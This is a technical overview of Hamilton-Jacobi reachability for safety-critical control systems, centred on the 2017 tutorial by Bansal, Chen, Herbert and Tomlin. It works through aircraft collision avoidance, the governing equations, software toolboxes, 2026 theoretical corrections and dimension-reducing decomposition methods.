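# "Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability: A Brief Overview and Recent Advances" (Bansal, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2017)

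## The 2017 tutorial and the safety question it answers

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines by feedback. An engineer starts with an equation for how a machine moves and a set of states it must never enter. The method then gives every starting state from which the machine can avoid that set, and the steering that avoids it, despite any wind, model error or action by another vehicle within stated bounds. The name combines the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that physicists have used since the nineteenth century, with "reachability", the question of which states a system can get to from which others.

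*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) is a tutorial paper on the method by Somil Bansal, Mo Chen, Sylvia Herbert and Claire Tomlin, all then at UC Berkeley. They wrote it for the 56th IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading annual meeting of control engineers, held in Melbourne from 12 to 15 December 2017. It is on pages 2242 to 2253 of the proceedings, according to the bibliography dblp. The four contributed equally, according to a note, and are listed alphabetically. They aimed to introduce the theory from the basics, acquaint readers with the software, survey recent ways to reduce the heavy computation the method requires, and show applications to systems where failure is dangerous.

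Bansal is now an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford. Chen, who finished his doctorate under Tomlin in 2017, was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab and then moved to Simon Fraser University, where he directs the Multi-Agent Robotic Systems Lab. Herbert, another of Tomlin's doctoral students, runs the Safe Autonomous Systems Lab at UC San Diego. Tomlin chairs Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. Bansal's SIA Lab announced in May 2026 that its members would help present a new reachability tutorial at that year's edition of the same conference.

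### Two aircraft, five miles apart

Bansal and colleagues introduce the problem with two airliners, which the US Federal Aviation Administration requires to stay at least five miles apart horizontally. The task is to find every situation in which the aircraft are still far enough apart, but no manoeuvre by one can prevent a breach if the other flies badly enough.

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. Two aircraft at the same altitude need six numbers, two for position and one for heading each, but separation depends only on where one aircraft is as seen from the other. Three are therefore enough, and Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, worked an earlier version of the example in three dimensions, the dimension being the count of numbers in the state. Let x₁ be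 how far the second aircraft is ahead of the first, x₂ how far it is to the left, and x₃ the angle between the two headings. If both fly at speed v, and the first turns at rate a and the second at rate b, then

dx₁/dt = −v + v cos x₃ + a x₂

dx₂/dt = v sin x₃ − a x₁

dx₃/dt = b − a

These equations, called the dynamics, give the state's rate of change. The −v term accounts for the first aircraft moving toward whatever is ahead of it, the sine and cosine terms account for the second aircraft's motion, and the products a x₂ and a x₁ appear because the coordinates rotate with the first aircraft when it turns. The general form is dx/dt = f(x, a, b), where f stands for any such rule.

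Player 1, the aircraft under the designer's collision-avoidance system, uses its turn rate as the control a. Player 2's turn rate is the disturbance b, a bounded input that the designer cannot choose and assumes will be the worst possible. The designer assumes the worst because a guarantee that holds against a hostile pilot also holds against a distracted one. Wind can also be treated as a disturbance, as Chen (2019) tells his students in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a designer may also use the disturbance to represent a constant of uncertain value, such as an aircraft's weight, but that the calculation then allows the weight to change from one instant to the next, so the result may be far more cautious than necessary.

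The target set here contains every state to avoid, meaning every state with the second aircraft within five miles of the first. With g(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − 5, it is the region where g(x) ≤ 0. (The word "target" sounds odd for a place no one wants to go. It fits better when engineers use the method the other way round, with a goal such as a landing zone as the target and the control working to get there.)

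The calculation runs backward in time from the target set. By convention, the time interval starts at a negative time t and ends at 0. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which Player 2 can force the system into the target set at some moment in that interval, whatever Player 1 does. Mitchell (2007) calls these states "doomed". The backward reachable set contains the states from which Player 2 can have the system in the target set exactly at time 0. The tube is the right choice for avoiding danger, because the set can miss cases where a pilot flies through the forbidden zone and leaves it before time 0.

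Mitchell and colleagues note that the tube in the aircraft example extends many miles in front of the first aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because aircraft always move forward. If two airliners fly head-on at eight miles a minute each, a 21-mile gap between them shrinks to five miles in a minute if neither turns. If the second airliner is instead six miles behind the first, on the same heading and at the same speed, the gap stays at six miles.

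### Why simulation cannot settle the question

Testing an avoidance system by simulation can miss a dangerous manoeuvre, because each run checks only one trajectory. The engineer picks a starting state and a behaviour for the second aircraft, runs the equations forward and records the smallest distance between the two aircraft. Suppose the second pilot can only turn left, turn right or fly straight, and chooses once a second for one minute. A single starting state then has 3⁶⁰ possible histories, more than 10²⁸. A real pilot can choose from a continuum of turn rates and moments to turn, so a dangerous manoeuvre may lie between two samples however finely the engineer spaces them.

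Simulation is still good at finding faults. Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (2007) described it as the typical way to disprove safety, since one unsafe run is enough, whereas a proof has to cover all trajectories from infinitely many states. If the controller has not yet been chosen, however, an unsafe run rules out only the controller used in that run, and another might have stayed safe from the same starting state. To classify a state as unsafe, the engineer must show that no response by Player 1 would avoid failure, and to classify it as safe, that Player 1 has a safe response to everything Player 2 could do.

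### Working forward and working backward

Reachability algorithms follow whole sets of trajectories at once, and they can begin at either end. Forward reachability starts with the initial states and computes where the system can go, while backward reachability starts with the dangerous states and computes where the system could have come from. The two are interchangeable for one kind of question. Mitchell proves that either direction gives the right answer when the only free input is a disturbance, whether because the system has no control input or because the designer has already fixed the controller.

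The equivalence fails when the question is whether a safe control exists. In Mitchell's example, a point moves right at unit speed while its control moves it up or down at up to unit speed. The point starts anywhere in a box with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and it must avoid a wall with x₁ between 5 and 7 and x₂ between −4 and 4. A point starting at (2, 0) has three units of time before it meets the wall but needs more than four to clear the top or bottom edge, so it cannot avoid a collision. Yet when the control works to keep the forward tube small, the tube stops at x₁ = 4, short of the wall, and the system wrongly appears safe. If the box instead spans x₂ from −4 to 4 and the wall spans x₂ from −2 to 2, the forward calculation makes the opposite error. Every starting point can now avoid the wall, but the tube reaches x₁ = 6 and overlaps it.

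The forward tube can give the wrong answer because it fixes the steering before the starting point. It contains a state if, for every way of steering, some starting point leads there, and different ways of steering may need different starting points. But a pilot has one starting point and wants to know whether any way of steering will save the aircraft from there. The backward tube fixes the starting point first. In the first example, its tip reaches back from the wall to x₁ = 1, inside the starting box, which correctly marks the danger. In the second, it stops at x₁ = 3, outside the box. The same argument applies when control and disturbance are both present, and only the backward tube is reliable in general. However, Mitchell also found that backward calculations are more prone to numerical instability, especially in systems whose trajectories draw together over time, where forward methods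 work best.

### What other methods gain and give up

Engineers had several other ways to guarantee safety in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues place their method among them. Computer scientists check software and digital circuits by modelling them as finitely many states with transitions between them. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the aircraft are always separated" or "every request to land eventually gets an answer", and a program checks every run of the model. Temporal logic can express a much wider range of requirements than staying out of a set of states. Mitchell and colleagues credit the approach with considerable success on purely discrete systems. But an aircraft moves continuously, so someone must first divide its state space into finitely many pieces, and a proof about the pieces applies to the aircraft only as far as they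 match its real motion.

SpaceEx, Flow\* and CORA are programs for analyzing continuous systems and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. They work forward from the initial states to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach. If that set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the system may have a real fault, or the approximation may be too loose. Forward methods are attractive largely because they scale. By 2007 Mitchell could cite results for systems with hundreds of dimensions, when no one had taken grid-based backward methods much beyond four. Much of that scale was possible because the systems had simple dynamics. Frehse (2008), who later led the work on SpaceEx, taught that the hardest step is computing how a whole set of states evolves over time, and that explicit solutions exist only for very simple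 dynamics. Most of these tools also solve a narrower problem, which is checking a controller that someone has already designed.

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe without computing a reachable set. It is a function of the state that is at or below zero on all initial states, is above zero on all dangerous ones, and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory from an initial state to a dangerous one would have to increase the function, so the system can never reach danger, and the proof holds for all time. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, can be used to search for such a function among polynomials, and this method is well suited to polynomial dynamics. Outside special classes of system, barrier certificates are hard to find. A failed search is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the certificate may need a polynomial of higher degree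 than the engineer tried.

Some backward methods keep the worst-case disturbance but save computation by representing the set as a polytope (a solid with flat faces) or an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid in twenty dimensions takes only 230 numbers to store, 20 for its centre and 210 for its shape. These methods suit affine systems, where the rate of change is a linear function of state and inputs plus a constant. The aircraft equations are not affine because they contain sines and products of turn rate and position, and an ellipsoid is a poor fit for a region that bends or has a notch.

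Bansal and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works with general nonlinear dynamics, with a control and a disturbance that oppose each other, and with sets of any shape, including sets with holes or several separate parts, but it requires much more computation. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could explore systems of one to three dimensions interactively, while four or five dimensions were slow but feasible on a computer with enough memory. The method therefore suits the two-aircraft problem, but it was impractical for a robot arm with a dozen state variables without some further idea.

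The guarantee also applies only to the exact solution of the equation, and a computer finds an approximate one. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that viability theory, a related approach to the same backward sets, already had numerical schemes whose errors were certain to fall on a known side, and that Hamilton-Jacobi methods did not yet have them. They preferred their own formulation because it locates the boundary of the set more finely than the grid spacing and provides information outside the set, which is needed to steer a vehicle that is still safe.

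### From pursuit games to reachable sets

The idea of two players comes from the theory of differential games, which the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In his study of pursuit and evasion, Isaacs worked out the regions from which a pursuer can force a capture. Here the second aircraft is the pursuer, the first is the evader, and the backward reachable tube is the capture region. Mitchell (2008), in *Continuous Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, credits Antony Merz with the 1972 analysis of the game between two identical vehicles, which is the same as the aircraft problem.

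Isaacs's equations require a smooth solution, which games seldom have. The value function, which describes the game's outcome, has a kink where the best escape switches from a left turn to a right turn, so it has no derivative there to put into the equation. In 1984, Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved that the value of such a game is the viscosity solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a type of generalized solution that can have kinks and is still unique.

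Tomlin and her collaborators needed several attempts to turn this into a usable calculation of the tube. Their first version allowed the solution to jump, which made accurate computation difficult. A second worked numerically but was unsound for some problems with nonconvex sets. The 2005 formulation, which the tutorial follows, makes a small change to the game. The outcome of a standard game depends only on where the system is at time 0, so Player 1 could pass through the target set and leave again without the visit counting. Mitchell and colleagues let Player 2 freeze the motion at any moment. Player 2 can then stop the system as soon as it touches the target set, so the visit counts. They proved that the changed game yields exactly the tube, checked their numerical results against the known analytic solution for the two vehicles, and put the MATLAB code on the web.

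## How the method computes safe states and a safe controller

To find the states from which Player 2 can force the system into the target set, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* sets up a game with a score. It computes the score that would result from each state if both players played their best, and the sign of that score shows whether Player 2 can succeed from there. The slope of the score then determines how Player 1 should steer.

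### What each player knows

Each player chooses a signal, which is an input for every moment from t to 0. The outcome depends on what the players know about each other's choices. If both had to commit to whole signals in advance, neither could measure the state and respond to it, as a real controller does. If Player 2, the disturbance, could see Player 1's whole signal beforehand, it could react to inputs that Player 1 had not yet applied.

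Bansal and colleagues adopt a compromise from Mitchell and colleagues, in which Player 2 picks a non-anticipative strategy. This is a rule γ that assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal. If two control signals agree up to some moment, the disturbance signals assigned to them must also agree up to that moment. Player 2 therefore knows everything Player 1 has done so far, including the current input, but nothing about Player 1's future inputs.

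Seeing the other player's current input can change the outcome. Suppose that dx/dt = (a − b)², that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that Player 1 wants x to grow. If Player 2 sees a before choosing b, it can set b = a and keep x still. If Player 2 has to choose first, its best choice is b = 0, and Player 1 would then set a = 1, making x grow at unit speed. The advantage disappears when control and disturbance enter the dynamics in separate terms, as they do in the aircraft equations. In that case, according to CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs*, a help page from a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon, the solution is the same as if both players reacted only to the state.

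The guarantee has to cover the worst gust within the bounds for any control the pilot applies, even though real wind does not respond to the pilot. Mitchell and colleagues add that the unsafe set under this rule is never smaller than the one for players who react to the state, so any error makes the result more cautious.

### The score and its equation

The score is g(x(0)), the value of g at the final state. Since g is at or below zero exactly on the target set, Player 2 wins if the score is at or below zero. A suitable g always exists, because the designer can use the distance to the edge of the target set, counted as negative inside. Player 1 tries to make the score large and Player 2 tries to make it small. The value function G(t,x) is the score under best play from state x at time t:

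G(t,x) = min over γ, max over a(·), of g(x(0))

(Strictly, these are an infimum and a supremum, because the players may approach the best score without attaining it.) The backward reachable set is the region where G(t,x) ≤ 0.

No computer can try every strategy, so the method uses dynamic programming, which splits a long decision into a short first step and the best continuation. Chen derives the equation for his students in this way. During a short time δ, the state moves from x to about x + δ f(x,a,b), so

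G(t,x) = max over a, min over b, of G(t+δ, x + δ f(x,a,b))

The minimum is on the inside because Player 2 chooses b knowing a. For small δ, the quantity on the right is close to G(t,x) + δ ∂G/∂t + δ ∇G·f(x,a,b). Here ∇G, the gradient, lists how fast G changes with each state variable, and ∇G·f is the rate at which the motion changes the score. Subtracting G(t,x) from both sides and dividing by δ gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

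∂G/∂t + H(x,∇G) = 0, with G(0,x) = g(x)

H(x,∇G) = max over a, min over b, of ∇G·f(x,a,b)

H is called the Hamiltonian. Each player now chooses an input at each state and instant instead of a whole signal. The derivation assumes that G is smooth, but where G has a kink, it still solves the equation in the viscosity sense.

The safe control is the a that attains the maximum in H. For the two aircraft, let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the three entries of the gradient. The terms of ∇G·f that contain an input are then

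a (G₁x₂ − G₂x₁ − G₃) + b G₃

Player 1 should turn as hard as possible, left if the bracket is positive and right if it is negative. The worst the other pilot can do is turn hard right if G₃ is positive and hard left if it is negative. Once a computer has stored G, the avoidance system only has to look up three slopes of G and check the sign of the bracket.

### A worked example, and why safety needs tubes

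A point moves along a line with dx/dt = a + b and must avoid the target set |x| ≤ 1, so g(x) = |x| − 1. Let |a| ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1.5, and write p for ∂G/∂x. The largest value Player 1 can give pa is |p|, and the smallest value Player 2 can give pb is −1.5|p|. The Hamiltonian is therefore −0.5|p|, and the equation becomes

∂G/∂t − 0.5 |∂G/∂x| = 0, with G(0,x) = |x| − 1

Except near x = 0, the solution is G(t,x) = |x| − 1 − 0.5|t|. Its slope in x is 1 or −1, and it rises at rate 0.5 as t increases toward 0, so the two terms in the equation cancel. The backward reachable set is |x| ≤ 1 + 0.5|t|. With two units of time to go, every state with |x| ≤ 2 is effectively unsafe, although the dangerous region is only |x| ≤ 1.

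The slope of G is positive on the right and negative on the left, so the safe control is full speed away from zero. The disturbance is stronger, so the point still moves toward zero at a net speed of 0.5. A point that starts at 2.2 ends at 1.2, which is 0.2 outside the target set and matches G(−2, 2.2) = 0.2. A point that starts at 1.8 enters the target set after 1.6 units of time. Near the middle, Player 2 can bring the point to zero and hold it there, so G equals −1 wherever |x| ≤ 0.5|t|. The slope there is zero, and no control can improve the outcome.

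Weakening the disturbance to |b| ≤ 0.5 changes the Hamiltonian to +0.5|p| and the value function to |x| − 1 + 0.5|t|, so the backward reachable set shrinks to |x| ≤ 1 − 0.5|t|. At |t| = 2 only the point x = 0 remains. For longer horizons the set is empty, because Player 1 can escape the target set before time 0 from any state. A designer who mistook this empty set for the unsafe set would conclude that every state is safe, including x = 0.5, which is already inside the target set.

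The backward reachable set also excludes states from which the system enters the target set but leaves before the final time. If dx/dt = 1 with no inputs and the target set runs from −1 to 1, the backward reachable set for five units of time runs from −6 to −4. A point that starts at −3 is outside this set, even though it passes through the whole target set before ending at 2. The backward reachable tube runs from −6 to 1, so it includes that starting point.

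For a tube, the score has to be the lowest value of g along the whole trajectory. Bansal and colleagues define the tube but refer readers to earlier papers for its equation. When Mitchell and colleagues let Player 2 freeze the motion, they arrived at

∂G/∂t + min{0, H(x,∇G)} = 0

An equivalent form appears in Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*:

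min{∂G/∂t + H(x,∇G), g(x) − G(t,x)} = 0

To apply this version, a computer compares the new G with g at every state after each step backward in time and keeps the smaller value. A state in the target set can then never drop out of the tube. In the example with the weak disturbance, H is never negative, so G stays at |x| − 1 and the tube is |x| ≤ 1 for every horizon. This is correct because the controller can keep a point that starts outside from ever entering, and a point inside has already failed. With the strong disturbance, H is never positive, so the tube and the reachable set are the same.

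### Goals, forward sets and constraints

If the target set is a goal, the players swap roles. Player 1 now wants a low score, so the Hamiltonian becomes the minimum over a of the maximum over b. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues take the minimum over an input if at least one choice of it must lead to the target set, and the maximum if every choice must. In the one-dimensional example, a control with |a| ≤ 1 facing a disturbance with |b| ≤ 0.5 can reach |x| ≤ 1 at time 0 from anywhere in |x| ≤ 1 + 0.5|t|. Chen calls this kind of set maximal, because the control makes it as large as possible, and calls the set of states to avoid minimal.

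The two Hamiltonians are easy to mix up. CMU Intent Lab defines the Hamiltonian with a maximum over the control but then uses a minimum in a collision-avoidance example, which would be correct only if the value function were positive, not negative, in unsafe states.

Forward reachable sets come from the same kind of equation, solved forward from a known function at the initial time. Reversing time also swaps the max and min, so a control chosen to enlarge a forward set maximizes the Hamiltonian.

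Many tasks combine a goal with a restriction on the way there, such as reaching a landing zone without leaving the permitted airspace. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, developed a method for such problems with nonlinear dynamics and two opposed inputs. Earlier approaches had either required linear systems or run into numerical trouble because the Hamiltonian could jump. Let c(x) be a function that is at or below zero where the system may go. The equation for reaching the goal at any time within the horizon is then

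max{c(x) − G, min{g(x) − G, ∂G/∂t + H}} = 0

where H is the Hamiltonian for reaching a goal. In a computation, this adds one comparison to the rule for tubes. After each step, the program takes the smaller of the new G and g, and then the larger of that result and c. A forbidden state therefore always keeps a positive value, however close it is to the goal. The goal and the constraints may also change with time.

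### The software and the Dubins car

The tutorial presents two pieces of software, ToolboxLS and BEACLS. ToolboxLS is a MATLAB library that Ian Mitchell first released in 2004, and an add-on called helperOC supplies vehicle models and simpler commands for reachability. BEACLS, by Ken Tanabe, reimplements both in C++ and runs the computation in parallel on graphics processors. In *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods*, Mitchell concedes that MATLAB is not the fastest environment for such equations, but he values its built-in graphics and being able to experiment without compiling code. His page for the library was last updated in September 2019. In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) found the MATLAB tools easy to use but slow. BEACLS was faster, but they found it hard to use because the problem has to be written in C++. They wrote a Python library intended to be both fast and easy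 to use.

All of these programs store G on a grid of states and work backward from time 0. The size of the grid grows exponentially with the dimension. At each grid point, they estimate the gradient from neighbouring values, pick the best a and b, compute the Hamiltonian and update G. The time step must be short enough that information crosses no more than one grid cell per step. In the one-dimensional example with the strong disturbance, the edge of the set moves at speed 0.5, so a grid spacing of 0.1 allows steps of at most 0.2.

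The tutorial's appendix takes the reader through helperOC with a Dubins car, a simple vehicle that moves forward at constant speed v and steers only by changing its turn rate. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading θ:

dp₁/dt = v cos θ + b₁

dp₂/dt = v sin θ + b₂

dθ/dt = a + b₃

The control appears in only one term of ∇G·f, namely a ∂G/∂θ. To reach the target set, the car should turn at its minimum rate (a hard right, if it can turn both ways) when ∂G/∂θ is positive and at its maximum rate when ∂G/∂θ is negative. To avoid the target set, it should do the opposite. The software does not derive such formulas, so the user has to work them out by hand and type them into one file for the control and another for the disturbance.

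A script then sets the grid, the target set and the time span. The target set is a cylinder because it combines a circle of positions with every heading. The script marks the heading as periodic so that 359 degrees is next to 1 degree. One option sets whether the control minimizes or maximizes, and another sets whether the script computes a set or a tube. The result is a red spiral in three dimensions, with heading on the vertical axis. Each horizontal slice shows the positions from which a car with roughly that heading ends up in the circle. These positions move around the circle as the heading changes.

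### A correction and an extension in 2026

Concluding from G(t,x) ≤ 0 that Player 2 can force the system into the target set requires a condition that the standard theorems lacked. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) added it in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible velocities is also possible. This holds automatically if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and ranges over a convex set such as an interval, as it does for the two aircraft and the Dubins car.

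In their counterexample, the dynamics are dx₁/dt = a + b and dx₂/dt = 1, where Player 1's control a can take any value from −1 to 1, but Player 2's disturbance b can only be −1 or 1. The obstacle is the single point (0, 0). The system starts at time t from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = t, so it can hit the obstacle only at time 0, and only if x₁ is exactly zero then. Suppose Player 1 begins with a = 0. Player 2 cannot choose b = 0, so at some moment x₁ is slightly off zero, say to the right. From then on Player 1 applies a = 1. Player 2's best reply, b = −1, stops x₁ from growing but cannot bring it back to zero, so the system misses the obstacle.

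Player 2 can make the miss as small as desired by switching b rapidly between −1 and +1. The value function is therefore zero at the starting state, and the old theorem wrongly classifies that state as unsafe. If b could take every value between −1 and 1, Player 2 would choose b = −a and hit the target.

Under the correction, an obstacle should also be a closed set, which includes its boundary, and a goal should be an open set, which does not, again because of the disturbance's advantage. In a second counterexample, b may take any value between −1 and 1, and the point (0, 0) is now the goal. Player 2 observes which way Player 1 starts to move and pushes the same way at full strength until time 0. Player 1 can then get as close to the goal as desired but never reach it, although the value function is again zero. Hirsch and colleagues trace the missing convexity condition to the 2005 paper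 by Mitchell and colleagues, and the closed goal to a 2015 paper by Fisac, Chen, Tomlin and Shankar Sastry.

The tutorial has both gaps. It requires the two input sets to be closed and bounded, and the dynamics to be bounded and to vary smoothly enough with the state, but it has no convexity condition. The first counterexample meets all of its requirements. Its definitions are otherwise right for obstacles, with a closed target set, g(x) ≤ 0, and a non-strict inequality, G(t,x) ≤ 0, but it uses the same closed target set for goals. It also says that Player 1 will "barely miss" the target from the boundary of the backward reachable set, which conflicts with its definition. In the one-dimensional example with the strong disturbance, a point that starts at x = 2 with two units of time left ends at exactly x = 1, which is in the target set.

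The tutorial's aircraft example does not meet even the requirement of bounded dynamics, because the term a x₂ grows without limit as the aircraft move apart. Hirsch and colleagues require only that speeds grow at most linearly with the size of the state, which is true of this example.

They write that practitioners need not worry about these points, and the mathematics supports this. When G is strictly positive or strictly negative, the old reading of its sign is correct even without the convexity condition. The reading can fail only where G is exactly zero, and a numerical solver cannot locate those states exactly. Missing convexity makes a safe state look unsafe, which is harmless, but a closed goal makes an unreachable goal look reachable. A small margin around zero prevents both errors.

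*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, August 2026) added a task to the five for which researchers already had equations. Those five are being in a set at the final time, reaching a set by then, avoiding a set throughout, and doing either of the first two while obeying constraints. In the new task, the system must either reach a target by the final time or be in a second set at the final time, and it must obey the constraints until it has done one or the other.

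Solving the two halves separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result. Suppose dx/dt = a + b, where Player 1 chooses a between 0 and 1 and Player 2 chooses b between −1 and 1. The system starts at x = −2 and runs for four units of time, and Player 1 wins if it reaches the interval from −1 to 1 or finishes below 1. Player 2 can keep the system from ever reaching the interval by holding b at −1, or make it finish at 2 or beyond by holding b at +1. Player 1 therefore loses each half on its own. But Player 2 cannot do both, because any path from −2 to a point at or above 1 passes through the interval, so Player 1 wins the combined game whatever either player does.

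The new task uses the same differential equation as reaching a goal under constraints, but with a different condition at the final time. Because that condition can include the value function of a later task, engineers can chain tasks. Hirsch and colleagues do this for two warehouse robots, where either the faster one must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or the slower one must do so within 40. From one starting position, the slower robot cannot reach the shelf in time and blocks the faster one, so the computed controller moves the slower robot out of the way. They also plan drug infusions with breaks between sessions, solving backward one period at a time. The results cover only tasks with a fixed time limit, and the computation still grows exponentially with the system's dimension.

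## The cost of extra dimensions and the ways around it

A grid with k points along each axis has kⁿ points in n dimensions, and a solver has to store and update G at each one. With 100 points per axis, the three-dimensional two-aircraft problem needs a million values, or 8 megabytes in double precision. Six dimensions need 10¹² values, or 8 terabytes, and ten dimensions need 10²⁰ values, or 800 million terabytes. Halving the grid spacing to improve accuracy multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ and doubles the number of time steps, because the time step has to shrink with the spacing. The work therefore grows 16-fold in three dimensions and 2,048-fold in ten.

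Engineers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Herbert writes in *What is Reachability Decomposition?*, a page from her laboratory, that it generally limits the plain grid method to systems with four or fewer state variables. A drone needs six even if it only flies in a vertical plane.

### Splitting the Dubins car

Some systems can be split into smaller subsystems without any loss of accuracy. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this on the Dubins car. Let p₁ be the car's position east, p₂ its position north and θ its heading. The eastward speed v cos θ and the northward speed v sin θ depend only on the heading. The pairs (p₁, θ) and (p₂, θ) are therefore self-contained subsystems, meaning that the evolution of each depends only on its own variables and the inputs. The two subsystems share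 the heading and the control a.

Suppose that there is no disturbance and that the car must not be in the square |p₁| ≤ 0.5, |p₂| ≤ 0.5 at time 0. The square is the overlap of two strips, one for each coordinate. The engineer solves one equation per strip, each on a two-dimensional grid:

∂E/∂t + max over a of [v cos θ ∂E/∂p₁ + a ∂E/∂θ] = 0, with E(0,p₁,θ) = |p₁| − 0.5

∂N/∂t + max over a of [v sin θ ∂N/∂p₂ + a ∂N/∂θ] = 0, with N(0,p₂,θ) = |p₂| − 0.5

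The value function of the whole car is the larger of the two, G = max{E, N}, so a state is unsafe only if both subsystems are unsafe. This is exact because the car is outside the square if it is outside either strip. If E is positive, some steering leaves the car outside the first strip at time 0, and therefore outside the square, wherever it is in the other direction. Conversely, any steering that avoids the square leaves the car outside at least one strip, so at least one of E and N is positive.

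With 251 points per axis, the direct calculation used a grid of 15.8 million points and took Chen and colleagues about 80 minutes on a desktop computer. The decomposed calculation used two smaller grids with 126,002 points in total and took about 30 seconds. The plotted results were indistinguishable, but the decomposed calculation should be slightly more accurate because the numerical scheme blurs the solution more in higher dimensions.

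The same group also computed sets that, to their knowledge, no earlier method could compute exactly. One was for a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, doing backflips in a vertical plane. The model's six state variables are two positions, two velocities, the tilt and the tilt rate. Horizontal and vertical motion both depend on the tilt but not on each other, so the model splits into two four-dimensional subsystems. Another set was for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover, which splits into subsystems of four, four and two dimensions. At 100 points per axis, this split reduces the number of values from 10²⁰ to about 200 million. The ten-dimensional case is easier than its size suggests, because the subsystems share no variables, controls or disturbances and are therefore three separate problems.

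### When the subsystems need opposite controls

Decomposition can fail when subsystems share a control. Suppose two tanks each leak half a litre a minute, and a single pump can move up to one litre a minute from either tank to the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of water and a is the pump rate, between −1 and 1, then

dx₁/dt = a − 0.5

dx₂/dt = −a − 0.5

Neither tank may run dry, so the states to avoid are those with x₁ ≤ 0 or x₂ ≤ 0. Considered alone, each tank can be kept from running dry forever if it starts with any water, because the pump can fill it faster than it leaks. The decomposed calculation therefore classifies as safe every state in which both tanks hold water. But the total falls by one litre a minute whatever the pump does, so if each tank starts with one litre, one must run dry within two minutes. The true unsafe tube also contains every state with x₁ + x₂ ≤ |t|, and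 the decomposed calculation misses those in which both tanks still hold water.

The same conflict affects goals. If each tank starts with one litre, the pump can ensure that either tank still holds a litre a minute later, but not both. In Herbert's version, a car must turn left for one subsystem and right for the other. Either turn is enough to avoid the overlap of two regions, but avoiding both regions entirely would require both turns.

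Chen and colleagues worked out which cases are exact for backward reachable sets without disturbances:

| Task | Shared control | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the overlap of two regions | Exact | Exact |
| Avoid both regions entirely | May certify unsafe states | Exact |
| Reach the overlap of two regions | May promise an unreachable goal | Exact |
| Reach either region | Exact | Exact |

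Researchers call the failure a leaking corner. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, a 2025 conference paper by He, Mariappan and colleagues, defines it as any state where the reconstructed value function differs from the true one. In the paper's simplest example, a point can move in any direction at up to one metre per second and has to reach a square that extends one metre from the origin along each axis. Each coordinate can change at full speed on its own, so for a horizon of 0.2 seconds the reconstructed set is a square that extends 1.2 metres. The true set has rounded corners, because the point can cover only 0.2 metres in that time and the reconstructed square's corner at (1.2, 1.2) is 0.28 metres from the goal.

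Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) had already tried to repair this error in *Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) check for it when they combine reachable sets for tasks with several parts. To repair it, He and colleagues look for states where the two subsystems have nearly equal values, because there the controller cannot favour one without harming the other. Their program recomputes those states in full dimensions and works outward to their neighbours until the values stop changing.

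In the example with the square, 1,344 of 10,201 grid points were wrong after ten time steps. The repair corrected all of them, and the whole calculation took half as long as a direct one. But for a six-dimensional quadrotor with 21 points per axis, computing a tenth of a second of motion took 263 seconds, including 251 for the repair. The repair works on the full grid, so its memory use still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

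### Timing and shared disturbances

Tubes need extra care because a subsystem's tube does not record when the subsystem enters its strip. Suppose a point starts at (−1, −3) at time 0 and both coordinates increase at speed 1, with no control. The point is inside the strip |p₁| ≤ 0.5 from time 0.5 to 1.5 and inside the strip |p₂| ≤ 0.5 from time 2.5 to 3.5, so it never enters the square. Yet it belongs to both tubes, so intersecting them wrongly includes it among the points that reach the square. This error is only overcautious if the square is an obstacle, but if the square is a goal, the point is counted as reaching a goal it never reaches.

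Chen and colleagues avoid this by intersecting the subsystems' sets at each moment, then taking the union over all moments. Without disturbances, the result is exact for goals. For obstacles, they prove it exact only if no set in the horizon is empty.

A car that cannot stop shows why that condition matters. Its speed can be anything from 1 to 3, and an obstacle covers positions 0 to 1. For any moment more than half a time unit ahead, the driver can choose a speed that keeps the car out of the obstacle at that moment, so the backward reachable set for that moment is empty. The union of the sets therefore covers only positions −0.5 to 1. But a car at −3 must eventually drive through the obstacle, and the true tube for a horizon of four time units reaches back to −4.

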